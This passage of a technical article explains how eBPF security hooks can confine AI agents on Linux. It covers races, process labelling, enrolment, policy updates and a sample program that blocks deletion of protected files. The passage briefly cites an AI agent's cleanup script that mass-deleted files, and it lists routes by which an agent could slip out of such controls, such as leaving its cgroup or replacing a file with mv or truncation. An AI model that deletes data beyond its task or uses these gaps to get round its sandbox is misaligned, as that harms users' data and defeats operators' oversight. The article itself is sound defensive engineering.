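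A user-space service can also resolve a path incorrectly even when nothing changes. On Linux, `/proc/self/cwd` refers to the working directory of the process that looks it up, so a service that resolves this path for an agent gets its own working directory instead of the agent's. A process may also have a different root directory from the service, so that even absolute paths resolve to different locations. Janus originally resolved paths in user space and mishandled several such cases. Garfinkel then moved path resolution into the kernel module, which called the kernel's own path-resolving function on behalf of the restricted program.

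File descriptors raise the same difficulty. Janus once kept its own record of whether each descriptor referred to a TCP or a UDP socket, to decide which ones to allow on a given port. The record became wrong when a program used `dup2`, which makes one descriptor number refer to whatever another refers to. Experienced Unix programmers had written this code, and nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite several years later. Janus then read the socket's type from the kernel, but another thread could still replace the socket between that check and the system call. Tetragon's map from descriptors to file names can become wrong in the same way as Janus's record.

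### Verdicts that arrive too late

Some designs use eBPF only to collect events and leave a user-space service to decide whether to allow each call. The service can use a large policy, consult other programs or ask a person. The eBPF program writes a description of the call to a buffer for the service to read. However, as Trail of Bits notes, an eBPF probe cannot block whatever produces the events. The system call therefore continues, and may well finish before the service reads the description.

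The service may also receive events late, in the wrong order or not at all. Fournier explains that under heavy load a file-open event can arrive before the event that records which program the process is running, so the service attributes the file access to the wrong program. Datadog reduces such mistakes by holding events for a few milliseconds and sorting them. That delay is sensible for detecting attacks but long for preventing deletions. By the developer's figures, Claude Code's cleanup script of September 2026 deleted a file about every two milliseconds, so at least one file would be gone before a service with that delay began to check the first deletion.

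Once the verdict arrives, the service can stop the process or alert someone, which may save the remaining files. To prevent the first loss, the kernel must have the verdict before it acts. An enforcer that keeps its policy in maps meets this condition. If a decision requires user space, the caller has to wait for it, as it did with Janus.

### What seccomp can and cannot judge

Seccomp is a Linux feature that filters the syscalls of a process and its children. Its filters use an older and simpler form of BPF. For `unlinkat`, a filter receives roughly the following:

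```
number:        263
architecture:  64-bit PC
argument 0:    AT_FDCWD
argument 1:    0x5581c0a3d2a0
argument 2:    0
```

Argument 1 is the address of the file name. A seccomp filter cannot read the memory at that address, so it can check the address but not the name. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, gives this restriction as the reason filters are safe from check-to-use races. The filter checks register values that the kernel has already saved, so no other thread can change them between the check and the call.

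A seccomp filter can't tell `data.csv` from `scratch.tmp`, because `unlinkat` takes a pointer to the path and the filter can't read the memory it points to. It can allow every `unlinkat` or refuse them all, which would also stop the agent from deleting its own temporary files. The filter can block the creation of internet sockets, because the address family is passed as a number, but it can't choose between destinations, because `connect` takes a pointer to the destination address. A filter must also check the architecture, since system call 263 is `unlinkat` on x86-64 but a different call in a 32-bit program.

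Since Linux 5.0, a filter can instead notify another process, the supervisor, and let it decide whether to allow a call. Sandlock, a sandboxing tool covered in a later section, uses these notifications. The caller waits until the supervisor decides, and the supervisor can read the file name from the caller's memory. Since Linux 5.5, the supervisor can then tell the kernel to continue with the original call.

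The reply "continue" reopens the race, because the kernel reads the name only after the supervisor has approved it, and another thread can change the name while the caller waits. *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions about the system call". Brauner, Cook and Kerrisk added strongly worded text on this point to the manual page after a report from Jann Horn of Google. According to the page, a supervisor should let a call continue only if the kernel or another security mechanism would still block it if its arguments were changed to something unsafe.

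The supervisor can avoid the argument race by not letting the original call continue. It copies the name into its own memory, decides whether to allow the call, performs the operation itself and returns the result, so the kernel never uses the caller's copy of the name. The manual page includes an example program that does this for `mkdir`, creating directories under `/tmp/` for the process it supervises. For `openat`, the supervisor can open the file and, from Linux 5.9, place the descriptor in the caller's descriptor table. The supervisor still has to interpret relative paths as the caller would, and guard against links that change before it acts.

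A signal can also interrupt the waiting call, and the caller may then reuse the memory that held the name. After each read, the supervisor must therefore confirm that the call is still waiting before it uses what it read. A newer option restarts some interrupted calls automatically, but according to the Linux kernel documentation it does not preserve the arguments, so the supervisor must decide again on each restarted call.

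### Deciding on what the kernel will use

Checking in a security hook is reliable because the hook runs after the kernel has copied the arguments and found the file or socket they refer to, but before it acts. For a deletion, the kernel copies the path once, resolves that copy, and locks the directory containing the name before it calls the `inode_unlink` hook. The lock prevents anyone from renaming or replacing the entry between the hook's decision and the removal.

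For `connect`, the kernel copies the destination address before it calls the `socket_connect` hook and uses the same copy to make the connection. The `file_open` hook receives the file the kernel found, whatever path or links led to it. Aqua Security matches each of these hooks to the syscalls that reach it, but notes that some syscalls have no security hook.

| Problem at the syscall boundary | What happens at the security hook |
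|---|---|
| A thread changes the name or address after the check | Closed, because the check and the operation use the kernel's copy |
| The name is missing from memory | Closed, because the kernel has already loaded and copied it |
| A link or the working directory changes | Closed, because the kernel has finished following the path |
| A descriptor comes to refer to another socket | Closed, because the hook receives the socket itself |
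| The verdict comes from user space | Closed only if the eBPF program decides by itself, using its maps |

These guarantees apply to the objects that the kernel passes to the hook. An eBPF program can lose some of the guarantees if it turns the objects back into text. For example, to check whether a file is under `/srv/data`, the program may walk up through the file's parent directories. The kernel has locked the directory that contains the file, but another process can move a directory further up during the walk. Trail of Bits points out that the kernel changes directory entries under locks that an eBPF probe cannot take. The program can avoid the walk by checking the inode of the file's own directory against a map, but a rule for a whole tree needs more than one such check.

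Rules that count or remember events can also have races, because the same eBPF program can run on several processors at once. If a policy allows ten deletions and two threads delete files at the same moment, both runs of the program may read a count of nine and allow the call. To prevent this, the program has to read and update the count in one atomic step.

A file can have several names, called hard links, and a rule about one does not automatically cover the others. Fournier, whose product builds its paths from kernel structures, tells rule authors to list every hard link to a file they care about. If the tool has already followed a symbolic link, a rule that names the link never matches, so the rule has to name the file's real location.

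The choice of hook doesn't determine whether the policy applies to a process. If an agent starts before the enforcer has recorded its cgroup, the agent can delete a file even though every check works as designed.

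## Binding the policy to the agent's processes

The deletion hook sketched earlier relied on `caller_is_agent()`. If this function returns the wrong result, the hook either lets the agent delete a protected file or stops somebody else's program from deleting its own file. An eBPF program can recognise the caller in four main ways.

| Identifier | What the program checks | Do children match? | How it fails |
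|---|---|---|---|
| Process name | A text of up to 15 characters that the kernel keeps for each process | Only until they run another program | A process can change its name, and unrelated programs can share one |
| Process number (PID) | The number of the calling process | No | Linux later gives the same number to another process |
| Cgroup | The group that the process belongs to | Yes | A process may move to another group, or ask a service outside the group to do the work |
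| Task storage | A value that the enforcer attached to the kernel's record of the process | Only if the enforcer copies the value | The copy fails, or a service outside the process tree does the work |

A program's name is most useful for finding the agent's first process. ActPlane's example rules define the agent as any process that runs a program named `claude`, and ActPlane then passes a label to that process's children. Checking for the name at each deletion would miss most deletions, because the caller is usually `rm` or `python`. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in rules about commands. A rule against running `git` doesn't cover a custom program that does the same job, although that program's connections and file writes still reach the hooks.

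A process number reliably identifies a process only while that process is alive. Fournier warns that if an enforcer stores its policy by number and misses some events under heavy load, a new process can inherit the old one's details. Datadog's product compares the inode of the program that a process is running with the one on record and rereads the process's details from `/proc` if they differ, but this happens too late to stop a deletion. ActPlane maps process numbers to policies, so it has to remove each entry promptly when the process exits.

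A child process starts in its parent's cgroup, but a process can later move to another group if it has write access to the process lists of the new group and of the nearest group containing both the old and new groups. Many Linux systems give each logged-in user a part of the cgroup tree to manage, and an agent running there with the user's rights could move itself out of its group. Root should therefore own the agent's group. Containers may create subgroups with their own identifiers, so the eBPF program should check whether the caller is in the agent's group or any group beneath it.

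Task storage is a type of map that attaches a value to the kernel's record of a process. The kernel frees the value together with the record, so a later process with the same process ID starts without it. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restricts AI agents in this way.

Neither cgroups nor task storage covers work that the agent hands to an already running service. If the agent asks a job scheduler to start a command, the new process is a child of the scheduler and belongs to the scheduler's cgroup. An administrator can block the agent from the Unix sockets (used for connections within one machine) on which such services listen.

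ContractWarden handles some of these cases by spreading the restrictions. When a restricted process opens a file or pipe for writing, any process that later opens it for reading takes on the writer's restrictions. The receiver on a Unix stream socket likewise takes on the sender's restrictions. A scheduler that accepted a request from the agent over such a socket would therefore become restricted, and would stay restricted while serving everyone else. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the method can restrict processes needlessly.

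### Passing the label to children

The kernel doesn't copy task storage when a process forks, so the enforcer has to do it. ContractWarden uses the `sched_process_fork` tracepoint, which the kernel reaches before the child runs any code. This sketch shows the idea, with `labels` as the task-storage map:

```c
SEC("tp_btf/sched_process_fork")
int BPF_PROG(inherit, struct task_struct *parent, struct task_struct *child)
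{
    struct label *from, *to;

    from = bpf_task_storage_get(&labels, parent->group_leader, 0, 0);
    if (!from)
        return 0;
    to = bpf_task_storage_get(&labels, child->group_leader, 0,
                              BPF_LOCAL_STORAGE_GET_F_CREATE);
    if (to)
        *to = *from;
    return 0;
}
```

Linux keeps a separate record, called a task, for each thread. ContractWarden attaches the label to the process's thread-group leader, normally its first thread, so that all the threads share it. `execve` replaces the program but keeps the task, so the label remains when a forked shell process executes `rm`.

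If a thread other than the leader calls `execve`, however, the kernel makes that thread the new leader and discards the old leader's record. An enforcer that keeps labels only on leaders must copy the label to the calling thread in a security hook that runs earlier in the same call.

The sketch also lets a child run without restrictions if the kernel can't allocate memory for its label. In that case `to` is empty, and a tracepoint cannot refuse the fork. The security hook `task_alloc` also runs during a fork but can return an error, so an enforcer that copies the label there can refuse the fork when it can't label the child.

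### ContractWarden's start-up gate

Inheritance protects only the processes that start after the first one has its label. If a launcher starts the agent and then registers it, the agent can delete files in the short time before registration, and any child it starts in that time never receives the label. ContractWarden avoids this by holding back the first process until the policy is in place.

The policy takes the form of a contract that covers every file and directory on a list. For each one, the contract allows access, denies it, or allows it on condition that any process that reads the data loses network access. A language model can suggest the choices, but a person has to confirm each one. The start-up then goes as follows:

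1. The launcher creates a child process, which waits on a file descriptor before running any of the agent's code.
2. The launcher obtains a pidfd for the child. This is a file descriptor that refers to one particular process, even if Linux later reuses its number.
3. It sends the pidfd, the task's identifiers and the contract over a Unix socket to the daemon, a privileged background service.
4. The daemon checks the sender's credentials and confirms that the pidfd and the process number refer to the same process.
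5. It writes the file rules to the maps and attaches the label to the child's task storage.
6. It reads the result back to confirm that the kernel holds what it wrote.
7. The launcher releases the child, which calls `execve` and becomes the agent.

If any step fails, the child stays blocked and the agent doesn't start. The daemon rejects a contract with missing, duplicate or unknown entries. It saves the old map values before changing them and restores them if an update fails partway through. Cui and colleagues tested six invalid or deliberately broken start-ups, and the agent didn't start in any of them.

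If the launcher crashes while the child is waiting, the other end of the child's file descriptor may close, and the child's read then returns no data. The child has to treat this as a failure and exit, because continuing would start the agent with no policy.

ContractWarden also places the processes in a cgroup, but only to determine when to remove the policy. An agent's first process may exit while its background processes continue, so the launcher waits until the cgroup is empty.

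### Enrolment in BpfJailer

Meta uses an eBPF system called BpfJailer to restrict processes, including internal AI agents (Ngai, 2025, *Kernel-Resident Regex and Jails*). BpfJailer keeps its state in task storage and copies it to child processes. Wisehart, in *BpfJailer*, describes four ways to enrol the original process.

Socket enrolment resembles ContractWarden's gate. To start a virtual machine, for example, a small client process contacts the BpfJailer service over a Unix socket, puts itself in a jail and then replaces itself with the virtual machine program. If the service is down, the virtual machine can't start. Meta found this method brittle, partly because open-source and older programs were hard to adapt to BpfJailer's interface. It therefore added enrolment by executable path, by cgroup path and by an attribute stored with the executable file, none of which requires the program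 to use that interface.

Matching processes by executable path works poorly for many agents. An agent written in Python or JavaScript runs in an interpreter that unrelated programs also use, and a copy of the executable has a different path. Matching by cgroup path avoids both problems if whatever starts the agent always places it in the right cgroup.

A file attribute stays with the executable when it moves within a filesystem, but anyone who can write to the file may be able to change the attribute. *One Layer of the Onion* (Lilly and Wisehart, 2026) describes a version with signature checks for the servers that run WhatsApp's confidential virtual machines. When a program starts, a security hook reads the attribute, which names a role (a set of rules). The hook then checks a signature on the file's contents against that role's certificates and enrols the process only if the signature matches.

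The signature prevents a modified program from gaining a role with extra rights. It helps less with a role that only removes rights, because a copy of the program without the attribute would start with no role. An administrator who enrols agents this way also needs a strict default for programs without a role.

An eBPF program that chooses the policy during `execve` closes the start-up gap without a separate launcher. *BPF interface for applying Landlock rulesets*, a set of kernel patches proposed in July 2026, would do the same for Landlock, a Linux feature that processes use to restrict themselves. A supervisor would prepare the rules in advance, and an eBPF program would choose which of them, if any, to apply as each program starts.

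### Adding rules to inherited ones

BpfJailer can apply up to four roles to one process. On Meta's development servers, users receive one policy and their agents receive a second on top of it. A container can likewise have one set of rules while the program inside it has a stricter one. An added role can also grant an exemption, for example to one process that a container needs in order to start. Control over enrolment is therefore important, because an agent that could enrol itself in an exempt role would escape the outer policy.

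ActPlane doesn't allow such exemptions. It groups rules into domains, each of which covers a process and its descendants, and defines a domain's policy as its parent's policy plus local rules. A main agent can therefore start a sub-agent and forbid it to delete anything under `tests/`, but cannot lift the administrator's ban on `data/`.

Agents can submit new rules during a run. A checker inside the kernel records which rules each domain has inherited and rejects any change that would remove or weaken one.

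The checker also rejects new labels that would satisfy an exception in an inherited rule. For example, an inherited rule might forbid `git commit` unless the tests have passed, which ActPlane records with a label. Without this check, an agent could add a rule that gives the label to a process that never ran the tests.

The two systems also differ in how restrictions end. In ContractWarden, starting another program or deleting a file rule doesn't restore network access that a process has already lost. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh subprocess to clear accumulated ActPlane labels, although child processes generally inherit labels. This can only be safe for labels from the agent's own rules, and the design elsewhere forbids clearing inherited safety labels.

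### Changing the policy during a run

An administrator can tighten the policy while the agent runs. In ActPlane's tests, a single new rule reached the kernel in 26.3 microseconds on average. A larger change is harder because one rule can fill many map entries. To protect a directory, for example, ContractWarden adds an entry for each file and directory already inside it. It also checks a file's parent directories to cover anything created later.

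Each map update is a separate operation, and eBPF programs on other processors continue to read the map between updates. Suppose an administrator switches protection from `drafts/` to `final/`. If the service deletes the old entries first, the agent can briefly delete files in both directories. Adding the new entries first avoids this, and at worst the agent briefly gets an unnecessary refusal. But the order doesn't solve every case, because when a rule and its exception are in separate entries, a program may read the new version of one and the old version of the other.

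ContractWarden uses a lock so that only one service process changes the maps at a time. The lock doesn't stop eBPF programs from reading a half-finished policy. Cui and colleagues therefore propose keeping two copies of the policy maps, with one more entry that selects the active copy:

1. While eBPF programs use copy A, the service writes the complete new policy to copy B and checks it.
2. The service changes the selecting entry from A to B in one atomic write.
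3. Each eBPF program reads this entry once, at the start of a decision, and uses the same copy until the end.

A program that read the entry just before the switch may still be using copy A, so the service has to wait for such programs to finish before it writes to that copy again. Creating and opening a file also involves more than one hook, and the policy may change between them, so the hooks may apply different versions of it.

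ContractWarden does not yet have this switch. Until it does, the simplest way to make a complicated change is to pause the agent's processes, update the maps and resume the processes.

### Full maps and stale entries

An ordinary eBPF hash map has a maximum size that the developer sets in advance. Fournier describes how entries that are never removed can fill a map, so that it can't accept new ones. This can happen even if the enforcer tries to clean up. For example, if it adds an entry when `connect` begins and deletes it when the call returns, connections that never complete leave their entries in place.

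If the map records which processes belong to agents, the enforcer can't register another child process once the map is full. The deletion hook then finds no entry for the child and treats it as an ordinary process. To prevent this, the enforcer should refuse the fork or use a cgroup check that doesn't need an entry for each child.

Another type of map evicts the least recently used entries to make room. That can be reasonable for a cache, but evicting an agent's entry would remove the agent's restrictions without any error. According to Fournier, the eviction is also approximate, so the kernel may drop entries before the map is full.

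Task storage has no such fixed limit on the number of processes. Its memory use grows with the number of labeled processes, and Fournier warns that this growth is hard to predict. Datadog prefers to allocate memory for maps in advance, so that they don't need more when the machine is already short of it. An administrator can limit the number of labels by limiting the number of processes in the agent's cgroup.

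ContractWarden rejects any contract that expands to more than 4,096 entries, so the administrator learns that the contract is too large before the agent starts. ActPlane supports up to 128 rules at once, and BpfJailer supports up to 10,000 jails, each holding any number of processes.

ContractWarden also has only 64 positions for tasks, because it represents each task by one bit in a 64-bit number. A finished task's position isn't immediately safe to reuse, because files the task wrote may still carry its bit, and a process that reads one of them would then fall under the new task's rules. Cui and colleagues suggest adding a generation number, tracking every remaining copy of the bit, or never reusing a position. The last option is the simplest, but ContractWarden would run out of positions after 64 tasks.

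### Keeping the enforcer in place

An enforcer whose links and maps are pinned continues to work if its user-space service crashes. Tetragon's `--keep-sensors-on-exit` option leaves the policy active after the Tetragon process exits. The administrator still needs to know that the service has stopped, and blocked operations may be too rare to show whether enforcement is working. *UDP send kfunc via BPF netpoll* (Liu, Tardy and Wisehart, 2026) proposes that the eBPF programs themselves send regular messages over the network.

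Meta has removed the service from some machines. A small program loads BpfJailer early in the boot process, pins its programs, links and maps, and exits before the machine switches to its normal filesystem. Enforcement is active before any workload starts, and there is no service for an attacker to take over. However, administrators can't upgrade or remove the eBPF programs without a reboot, and processes can no longer enrol through a socket.

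Pinning doesn't protect the programs from root, so the agent has to run without root or eBPF capabilities, as Cui and colleagues also assume. It also shouldn't have access to the enforcer's control socket or policy files. An agent that needs root to install packages could ask a separate service that installs only approved ones.

Protection against root is much harder. BpfJailer uses its own security hooks to block other programs from accessing its maps and programs, and it blocks the loading of kernel modules. Clients also connect to a server only if its boot files pass a check, which shows that BpfJailer started. Even so, Wisehart reports that the team had to cut back its early goals because restricting root was so difficult. Linux has no simple general mechanism for this. LWN's *Securing BPF LSMs against tampering* reports that Christian Brauner asked at a 2026 kernel summit for a way to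 guarantee that nobody can remove eBPF security programs or alter their private data.

Signatures deal with part of the problem. Linux added support for signed eBPF programs in version 6.18, as Alden (2025) reports in *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected*. The bytecode changes during loading to fit the running kernel, so a signature on the original program wouldn't match the version the kernel checks. The developer instead signs a small loading program together with the data it installs.

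*BPF signing*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that the kernel records whether a program has a valid signature but still accepts unsigned ones. To refuse them, a security module has to return an error from the `bpf_prog_load` hook. Loading a signed program still requires `CAP_BPF` and passing the verifier's checks. A valid signature also doesn't protect a map that an administrator needs to update, so the enforcer has to restrict access to its policy maps separately.

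On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Cisco released Shirudo, an open-source system that combines several of these protections. Its main purpose is to block attacks on known vulnerabilities until administrators can install a permanent fix, but it is also intended for sandboxing AI agents, according to Linuxiac's *Cisco and OpenAI Unveil Shirudo, an eBPF-Based Linux Security Platform*. Shirudo has no permanent daemon. Administrators distribute its protections as signed packages through container registries, and the target machine verifies each signature before loading the package. Shirudo also uses BPF LSM to guard its own programs and data against an untrusted root user, according to Borkmann and Fastabend's *shirudo* (2026).

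Shirudo also uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip, to support a verifiable record of each protection loaded or removed. According to OpenAI, operators can use this record as evidence of whether a system meets their security requirements. The record can reveal that a protection was removed but doesn't prevent the removal, so it complements the BPF LSM checks.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Cisco Release Open-Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems* reports that Shirudo is a pre-release, and that production use requires a TPM 2.0 chip and a kernel with Shirudo's own patches. Cruzado reports in *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo for Linux Runtime Security* that while Shirudo enforces its restrictions on eBPF, Cilium, a system that connects containers, cannot start its eBPF networking, and Tetragon and the security monitor Falco cannot load their eBPF programs.

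## Blocking file deletion

Once the enforcer can identify the agent's processes, it needs to detect the calls that would destroy a file. Besides calling `unlink`, a program can destroy data by renaming another file over the original or by changing the original's contents in place.

| Operation | What it destroys | Inode hook | Path or file hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| `unlink`, `unlinkat` | One name, and the data too if that was the last name | `inode_unlink` | `path_unlink` |
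| `rmdir`, `unlinkat` with the flag `AT_REMOVEDIR` | An empty directory | `inode_rmdir` | `path_rmdir` |
| `rename` and its variants | The old name, and any file that already had the new name | `inode_rename` | `path_rename` |
| `truncate` | Everything past the given length | `inode_setattr` | `path_truncate` |
| `ftruncate`, `open` with the flag `O_TRUNC` | Everything past the given length, or the whole contents | `inode_setattr` | `file_truncate` |
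| `write` | The bytes it replaces | None | `file_open`, `file_permission` |

The hook names come from the Linux kernel's *Linux Security Module Hook declarations*. A program attached to `inode_unlink` never runs when a process removes a directory. `rm -r` removes each emptied directory by calling `unlinkat` with the `AT_REMOVEDIR` flag, and the kernel passes that call to the same function as `rmdir`.

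Truncation has separate hooks because kernel developers wanted to treat a file named by its path differently from one that a process already has open. *Create file_truncate hook from path_truncate hook* (Noack, 2022) proposed the split, and Mickaël Salaün's *Landlock updates for v6.2* brought it into Linux 6.2. Previously, `path_truncate` covered both cases. `inode_setattr` runs before any change to a file's attributes, including its size, so it covers every form of truncation in the table.

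### What a rule on `unlink` alone misses

Suppose an enforcer refuses to let the agent unlink `data.csv` and does nothing else. `rm data.csv` then fails, but all of these ordinary commands still destroy the old contents:

| Command | What happens to `data.csv` |
|---|---|
| `mv new.csv data.csv` | The kernel gives its name to `new.csv`, and the old file has no name left |
| `sed -i 's/,/;/g' data.csv` | `sed` writes a changed copy and renames it over the original |
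| `cp new.csv data.csv` | `cp` empties the file and writes the new contents into it |
| `python report.py > data.csv` | The shell empties the file before Python starts |

An agent may run one of these commands without trying to evade the rule. If `rm` fails while the agent is regenerating a file, an obvious next step is to redirect the new output to the old filename. If `report.py` then crashes, the old data is already gone.

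A program on `inode_rename` has to check both the file being moved and the file it would replace. If it checks only the file being moved, `mv new.csv data.csv` can replace a protected `data.csv`. If it checks only the file being replaced, the agent can move `data.csv` to a directory where no rule applies. When no file has the new name, the directory entry for that name has no inode, so the program must test for this before it reads the inode's fields. `renameat2` can also swap two files, and the kernel then calls `inode_rename` once for each direction.

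According to a Linux kernel commit, opening a file read-only with `O_TRUNC` can still truncate it, so a program that checks only whether the caller asked for write access misses this case. A program attached to the `file_truncate` hook catches both this case and `ftruncate`, because the kernel calls the hook before it changes the file's size.

Overwriting is hardest to stop at the moment it happens. The `file_permission` hook runs on each `write`, but a process can also map a file into its memory and change it there without any further syscall. The enforcer therefore has to refuse write access when the process opens the file. A later section covers the conditions that apply to this approach.

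ContractWarden covers opening, creating, truncating, unlinking and both ends of a rename. Cui and colleagues report that none of 30 test runs of these operations left a forbidden change on disk. However, its "deny" setting also blocks reading. The contract has no setting for data that an agent may analyse but not delete, which is probably what most people want for `data.csv`. ContractWarden also has no program on `file_truncate`. This matters little while "deny" prevents the agent from opening the file, but a read-only setting would need one to stop the agent from truncating a file by opening it read-only with `O_TRUNC`.

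### Inode hooks and path hooks

The kernel calls two security hooks for most changes to a directory. For `unlinkat`, the order in the Linux kernel's source code is as follows:

1. The kernel finds the parent directory, locks it and looks up the name.
2. It calls `path_unlink` with the directory entry and the parent's path. A path here means a directory together with the mount (the attachment of a filesystem to the directory tree) through which the caller reached it.
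3. It checks the caller's ordinary permissions and confirms that the filesystem supports deletion.
4. It locks the file's inode and refuses if the file is in use as swap space or as a mount point.
5. It calls `inode_unlink` with the parent's inode and the directory entry.
6. The filesystem removes the name.

A program on `path_unlink` therefore also runs on attempts that the ordinary permission checks would reject, while one on `inode_unlink` runs only on attempts that have passed them. Between steps 5 and 6, the kernel may find that another party, such as an NFS client, holds a delegation on the file, which is a promise to notify the holder before the file changes. The kernel then waits for the holder to give up the delegation and starts again from the lookup. Both hooks run again, so a rule that counts deletions may count one twice.

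The general permission hook, `inode_permission`, can't block the deletion of a particular file. Deleting a name requires permission on the directory, so the kernel never passes the file itself to this hook during a deletion. Stephen Smalley of the US National Security Agency pointed this out to Chavez (2005), who had hoped to drop a separate audit hook for deletions.

The path hooks give a program the mount, which it needs to work out a full path name, but they exist only in kernels built with the option `CONFIG_SECURITY_PATH`. Song Liu proposed always enabling the option, and Moore (2025), in *lsm: make SECURITY_PATH always enabled*, declined because only some security modules need the hooks. AppArmor, Landlock and several others switch the option on, so most distributions' kernels probably have it. Moore also warned against treating path and inode hooks as interchangeable. For example,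 the kernel locks the directory being removed after `path_rmdir` runs but before `inode_rmdir` does.

Some parts of the kernel skip the path hooks. Goldstein (2019), in *fanotify and LSM path hooks*, found that the NFS server, eCryptfs and overlayfs (the layered filesystem that most containers use) directly called the kernel's common rename function, which calls the inode hook but not the path hook. Goldstein thought this needed fixing. Viro (2019), in *fanotify and LSM path hooks*, replied that the path hooks were flawed in general, because the same filesystem can be mounted in many places, or in no place that the caller can see. A directory entry therefore has no single path name to check.

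The inode hooks are the better choice for a rule that refuses deletion. They also cover io_uring, an interface that lets a program queue file operations for the kernel instead of making a separate syscall for each. Fournier warns that a monitor of ordinary syscalls misses these operations. A patch in Viro (2026), *non-consuming variants of do_{unlinkat,rmdir}()*, shows that io_uring deletes files through the same internal function as `unlinkat`, so its deletions reach the same hooks.

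### A worked program for `inode_unlink`

The program below stops labelled processes from deleting listed files. The task-storage map `labels` marks the agent's processes. The listing omits the includes and the licence line.

```c
struct file_key {
    __u64 dev;
    __u64 ino;
};

struct {
    __uint(type, BPF_MAP_TYPE_HASH);
    __uint(max_entries, 4096);
    __type(key, struct file_key);
    __type(value, __u8);
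} protected_files SEC(".maps");

SEC("lsm/inode_unlink")
int BPF_PROG(protect_unlink, struct inode *dir, struct dentry *victim, int ret)
{
    struct task_struct *task = bpf_get_current_task_btf();
    struct inode *inode = victim->d_inode;
    struct file_key key = {};

    if (ret)
        return ret;
    if (!inode || !bpf_task_storage_get(&labels, task->group_leader, 0, 0))
        return 0;

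    key.dev = inode->i_sb->s_dev;
    key.ino = inode->i_ino;
    if (bpf_map_lookup_elem(&protected_files, &key))
        return -EPERM;
    return 0;
}
```

The program that blocks deletion resembles a test program in the Linux kernel (2020) that stops a process from deleting its own executable. The test program looks up the calling task's storage, compares the inode of the file being deleted with a stored one, and returns -EPERM if they match. Another kernel test uses a hash map keyed only by inode number. That is enough for a test with one file, but files on different filesystems can have the same inode number, so a real policy also needs the device number.

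Suppose `data.csv` has inode number 917511 on the partition with device number 8:2, and the map has an entry for it. The agent runs `rm data.csv`, and later the user runs the same command in another terminal.

| Step | The agent's `rm` | The user's `rm` |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permission check | Passes | Passes, since both run as the same user |
| Look up the process in `labels` | Finds the label copied from the agent | Finds nothing, so the program returns 0 |
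| Look up the file in `protected_files` | Finds the entry for 8:2 and 917511 | Does not happen |
| Return value | -EPERM | 0 |
| What the kernel does | Releases its locks and leaves the name in place | Removes the name and, as it was the last one, frees the data |
| What the terminal shows | "Operation not permitted" | Nothing |

If the agent deletes `scratch.tmp` instead, the program finds the label but no entry for the file, and returns 0. The program has to refuse the unlink to save `data.csv`, since killing the process would not stop the deletion.

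The service that fills the map can easily get the device number wrong. When it calls `stat` on `data.csv`, it gets 2050 for partition 8:2, but `s_dev` inside the kernel is 8388610, because the kernel packs the major and minor numbers differently. An entry with 2050 never matches, and the mistake can go unnoticed until the agent deletes the file. The service has to split the number from `stat` into its major and minor numbers and recombine them in the kernel's format.

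### Recognising a file by its inode

Rebuilding the device number isn't enough on Btrfs, because `stat` reports a different device number for each subvolume (a separate directory tree within one filesystem), while `s_dev` is the same for all of them. Files in different subvolumes can also have the same inode number, and therefore the same key. Ngai lists Btrfs device numbers among the problems Meta has yet to solve.

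Inode storage doesn't identify files by number. Like task storage, it attaches a value to the kernel's own record, in this case the inode. The service opens the file and marks it through the file descriptor. However, the mark is lost when the kernel drops an unused inode from memory, and it isn't restored when the kernel reads the inode back from disk. The service can prevent this by keeping the file open, which is practical for a few directories but not for thousands of files.

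A proof-of-concept patch, *Introduce LSM to protect pinned objects*, marks only the root directory of a filesystem, whose inode stays in memory while the filesystem is mounted. It blocks every `unlink` in that filesystem, as well as attempts to unmount it. This would suit an administrator who can keep all important data on a separate volume.

ContractWarden keys its entries by device and inode number. Each entry also records which tasks it applies to, so the enforcer can deny one agent a file that another can access. Everything already inside a protected directory needs its own entry, which makes the limit of 4,096 entries tight. Claude Code's cleanup script of September 2026 deleted nearly twelve times that many files.

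The walk up the directories also protects files added after the agent starts. If someone adds `/srv/data/2026/may/new.csv`, the eBPF program looks up the file, then `may`, `2026` and `data`, and stops when it finds an entry. It checks at most 32 levels. In a test by Cui and colleagues, a file at depth 31 matched and one at depth 32 didn't, so new files at depth 32 or deeper have no protection. A stricter design would refuse the deletion if the program checked 32 levels without finding an entry or reaching the top of the filesystem, but it would also block some harmless deletions in very deep trees.

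The walk can replace most of the entries, because a single entry for `/srv/data` would protect everything within 32 levels of it. Separate entries are still useful for files with hard links, since the walk starts from whichever name the caller used and may not pass through the protected directory.

The walk also stops at the top of each filesystem, because the inode hooks don't supply the mount information needed to continue into the parent filesystem. If another disk is mounted at `/srv/data/archive`, its top directory needs its own entry.

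A filesystem may give a deleted file's inode number to a new file, and an entry left over from the old file then protects the wrong one. ContractWarden removes entries when the kernel releases an inode, and in its tests a reused number had no leftover entry. An enforcer that does this has to check that the file has no names left, because the kernel also releases the inodes of existing files to save memory. For logs, Aqua Security's *security_inode_unlink* describes how Tracee records a creation time with the device and inode numbers, which helps distinguish an old file from a new one with the same number.

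### Recognising a file by its path

BpfJailer uses path rules because most people think of files by path, according to Wisehart. A pattern such as `/srv/data/` covers whatever is there now or added later, and Meta has thousands of patterns. Checking them in the kernel is much harder than looking up an inode number. The code for this is about 2,000 lines of eBPF and comes close to the verifier's limits on stack space and program length.

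The kernel stores each name in a file's path separately, with a link to the parent directory, instead of storing the full path as text. A program therefore has to collect the names from the file upwards, but a path pattern starts from the top. BpfJailer first makes a list of references to the names, for paths of up to 255 levels and names of up to 255 bytes. The references take far less space than the names themselves, which matters because an eBPF program has only 512 bytes of stack.

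It then matches the list against a state machine stored in maps. Each state represents the part of a pattern that has matched so far, and the next name determines the next state. For the pattern `/containers/*/data/`, it would work roughly like this:

| Current state | Next name in the path | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `containers` | A |
| A | Any name | B |
| B | `data` | Protected |

The path `/containers/7f3a/data/may.csv` reaches the last state at `data`, so the rest of the path does not affect the result. Patterns that begin with the same directories can share states, and the wildcard lets one rule cover containers whose paths include a random identifier. BpfJailer also caches its result for an inode and discards it after a rename or a change to the mounts. Meta is also working on support for regular expressions, which Ngai describes compiling into a similar state machine.

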